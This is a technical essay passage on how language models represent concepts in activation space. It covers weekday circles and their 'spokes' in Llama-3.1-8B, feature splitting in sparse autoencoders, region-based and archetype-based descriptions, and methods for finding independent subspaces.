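In a nearest-mean partition, the point halfway between two neighbouring prototypes lies on the boundary between their regions, which suggests an ambiguous input. But if concepts are directions, that point has every feature the prototypes share at full strength and every feature that distinguishes them at half strength. The point halfway between a sad poem and a cheerful one would then represent a poem of middling mood, which readers might find clear.

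Days of the week are a harder test because language models arrange them in a circle, which needs at least two dimensions rather than a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports these circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and finds that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them when adding days or months.

On an ideal circle of radius 1, the straight-line midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.97 from each of them but only 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday. The possible readings therefore differ on what lies halfway.

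| Reading | Halfway between Monday and Thursday |
|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | on the boundary between Tuesday and Wednesday |
| One direction per day | Monday and Thursday, each at half strength |
| Continuous ring, moving along the arc | around midnight between Tuesday and Wednesday |

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) tested whether points between the weekdays are meaningful in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activation vectors for each weekday and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven resulting prototype points. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the weekday's vector around the curve in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28 and on the output. Moving the vector had little effect near each weekday and a large effect in between, so the response rose in steps. The zones of low sensitivity also extended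 inwards and outwards from each weekday, like spokes.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose vectors would land between the spokes. Naming a time of day shifted a weekday's vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. When they moved a vector halfway to the next day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance off the circle, along the difference between early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day along a direction almost perpendicular to the circle.

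Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce vectors in the gaps between the spokes either. The vectors stayed near the spoke of one of the two days and moved inwards as the odds became more even. At even odds, they were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. None of the three readings in the table predicts this.

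In natural text, vectors for the same weekday were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts that ended in a weekday, substituted each of the other six days, and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The typical scatter within a weekday fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. Most of the scatter therefore came from the preceding text, which shifted the vectors for all seven days together. This supports treating the weekday as one of seven regions and the context as a vector that can be added to any of them.

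Nobody has established that low sensitivity reliably marks where natural activation vectors lie, so the evidence for separate regions is strongest where several tests agree. Part of the step pattern also comes from the output scores for weekday names. Weekdays are discrete, so colours or temperatures could behave differently. The pattern also depends on the layer. Bhalla and colleagues moved vectors between the Wednesday and Thursday prototypes at layer 19 of the same model and found that the output probabilities changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes when they intervened at layer 28, where few later layers remain to turn a gradual change into a step.

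### Features that split

A circle also shows why a larger dictionary can contain more features without revealing more concepts. Suppose a sparse autoencoder can use only one direction at a time to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1. The largest error is 0.43 with seven evenly spaced directions, 0.22 with 14, and 0.11 with 28. Larger dictionaries reduce the error by splitting the same circle into smaller arcs. If the autoencoder could use two directions at a time, four directions (up, down, left and right) would be enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

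Bhalla and colleagues tested five designs of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). None represented the curves for concepts such as years, colours and temperature with a small, fixed group of features. Individual features covered short, overlapping stretches of each curve, with a good deal of redundancy. For years, some features became active every ten years, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who examined just one of these features would learn little about how the model represents years. Many of the recovered directions therefore work like detectors for small regions.

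Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from regions instead. They describe an activation vector as

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z,

where μ_k is the centre of region k and W_k contains ten directions that apply only within that region. Both the centres and the directions come from fitting the model to 100 million activation vectors, without category labels. Some regions of Llama-3.1-8B covered a broad theme such as films, and others a single word such as "National", with the local directions separating its uses.

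The breadth of their regions also depended on how many they asked for. Increasing the number from 1,000 to 32,000 made narrow regions more common, especially in Gemma-2-2B, while most of Llama's stayed broad. The number of regions is therefore a poor estimate of how many concepts a model has.

Moving an activation vector towards one of these centres usually steered the model's output better than using a sparse autoencoder's feature, often scoring about twice as high on a measure that combined coherence with closeness to the intended concept. Shafran and colleagues also found that, on average, 75 per cent of the sparse autoencoder features active in their examples could not be interpreted directly from the context. Regions with local directions are thus a useful description, but they don't fully solve the counting problem, because if regions follow individual words, a direction for formality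 has to be repeated in every region where formality varies.

### Sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, which replaces the single list of directions with groups of prototype-like points called archetypes. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, using non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the activation vector is the sum of these averages. For a patch showing a rabbit, one group might contribute a mixture of animals, another a mixture of positions in the picture, and another a mixture of near and far.

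Archetypes are the corners of a convex region, so an archetype for mines in the sonar network would be more like the corner (1, 0) than the mean (0.8, 0.3). The hypothesis also limits how far a vector can usefully move toward a concept such as "rabbit", because a mixture cannot contain more than 100 per cent of one archetype, whereas a direction has no end. Fel and colleagues suggest that this might be why pushing a vector far along a feature's direction often stops helping or makes the results worse.

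The idea fits how attention works in transformers. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between patches or words, outputs a weighted average of vectors. A layer adds the outputs of its heads together, and Fel and colleagues prove that this sum always has the form their hypothesis requires. But the proof covers only what attention adds to a layer, and transformers also contain feed-forward layers that change activation vectors in other ways.

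They describe their experimental evidence as preliminary. In one test, they reconstructed each picture's patch vectors as mixtures of archetypes, which were themselves mixtures of those vectors. About ten archetypes per picture matched the sparse autoencoder's accuracy. But the comparison is uneven, because the archetypes were fitted to each picture separately while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all of them. The test also used only one group of archetypes, so it doesn't show that several groups add together.

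In another test, straight lines between patch vectors quickly left the area where real vectors lie, while paths through neighbouring vectors stayed close to it. Fel and colleagues count this in favour of their hypothesis, but I think it is at best neutral. A sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between two points in it should stay inside. The hypothesis can explain the result only if different groups are active for different patches, or if real vectors fill only part of the space available to them.

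Even if the hypothesis is true, a layer's activation vectors are not enough to identify the groups. Suppose the vectors fill a regular hexagon. The hexagon is the sum of two triangles, which suggests two groups of three archetypes, but it is also the sum of three line segments, which suggests three features that each vary between two extremes. Both descriptions fit every point equally well. Fel and colleagues prove that this problem is general, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between the decompositions.

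### A separate partition in each subspace

The weekday results suggest a simpler way to combine the readings. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. If weekday, tense and topic each have their own subspace, an analyst can divide each subspace into regions separately. *Representation Learning* calls several clusterings in parallel "multi-clustering". With two prototype points in each of twenty subspaces, 40 points are enough to distinguish all 1,048,576 combinations. A vector could then lie on the boundary between two topics and also at the prototype for past tense.

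Some subspaces may need a curve instead of a partition. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) considers this for models that read series of numbers with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It proposes that near a reference point (μ0, σ0), the average activation vector is approximately

c(μ, σ) = c(μ0, σ0) + u(μ) + v(σ),

where u and v trace curves in independent subspaces. It also allows that other decompositions might be possible, including the one that Fel and colleagues propose.

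When the categories are known, an analyst can find a subspace by changing one property of the input and keeping the rest the same, as Gupta and colleagues did with weekdays. Huang and Hahn's method works without known categories. It rotates the activation space, divides the rotated coordinates into groups, and measures how far each recorded vector is from its nearest neighbour within each group. It then adjusts the rotation to minimize these distances.

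An example with four points shows why this can work. Suppose one property sets the first coordinate to -1 or 1, an independent property does the same for the second, and we record one vector for each combination. In either coordinate alone, every point has the same value as another point, so all the nearest-neighbour distances are zero. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each axis mixes the two properties and the values spread out to -1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so two of the four points are now 1.41 from their nearest neighbour. To decide how many subspaces to use, Huang and Hahn start with small ones and merge any two that still carry too much information about each other.

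They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information whose role in the model was known from earlier research, such as the previous word and the name of a sentence's subject. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a different input, and measured how much the effect on the output was concentrated in a few subspaces. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (all in one), the method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering sparse autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. These results are for the best settings, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The clustered features did better than the method on some individual measures.

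The subspaces often had a consistent meaning. For one occurrence of the word "a", four subspaces of the same layer carried the word itself, the previous word "under", the position in the text (about 118) and the topic (licences and permission). Huang and Hahn also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts containing a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. The model repeated the false statement about 60 per cent of the time. When they replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person, the rate rose to 100 per cent. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the false statement.

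Bhalla and colleagues instead group the features of a sparse autoencoder by which ones are active together and which exclude each other. Features that cover different parts of the same curve are rarely active together, so strong exclusion can show that two features belong to the same concept. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found another for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. Comparing the features' directions did not reliably identify such groups. They regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the pattern.

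Huang and Hahn's method assumes that subspaces are at right angles to each other, which limits how many can fit. It starts with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small have room for at most 24. A property with only a few values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, might need just one or two dimensions and could go undetected inside a larger subspace. Smaller subspaces would help, but if the model's subspaces also overlap in direction, no rotation can separate them completely.

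Both methods also rely on the recorded inputs to show which properties vary independently. In the photographs of camouflaged tanks, tanks and morning light don't vary independently, so the recorded vectors would provide no basis for putting them in separate subspaces. An analyst who doesn't choose the categories beforehand still has to collect inputs varied enough to separate them.
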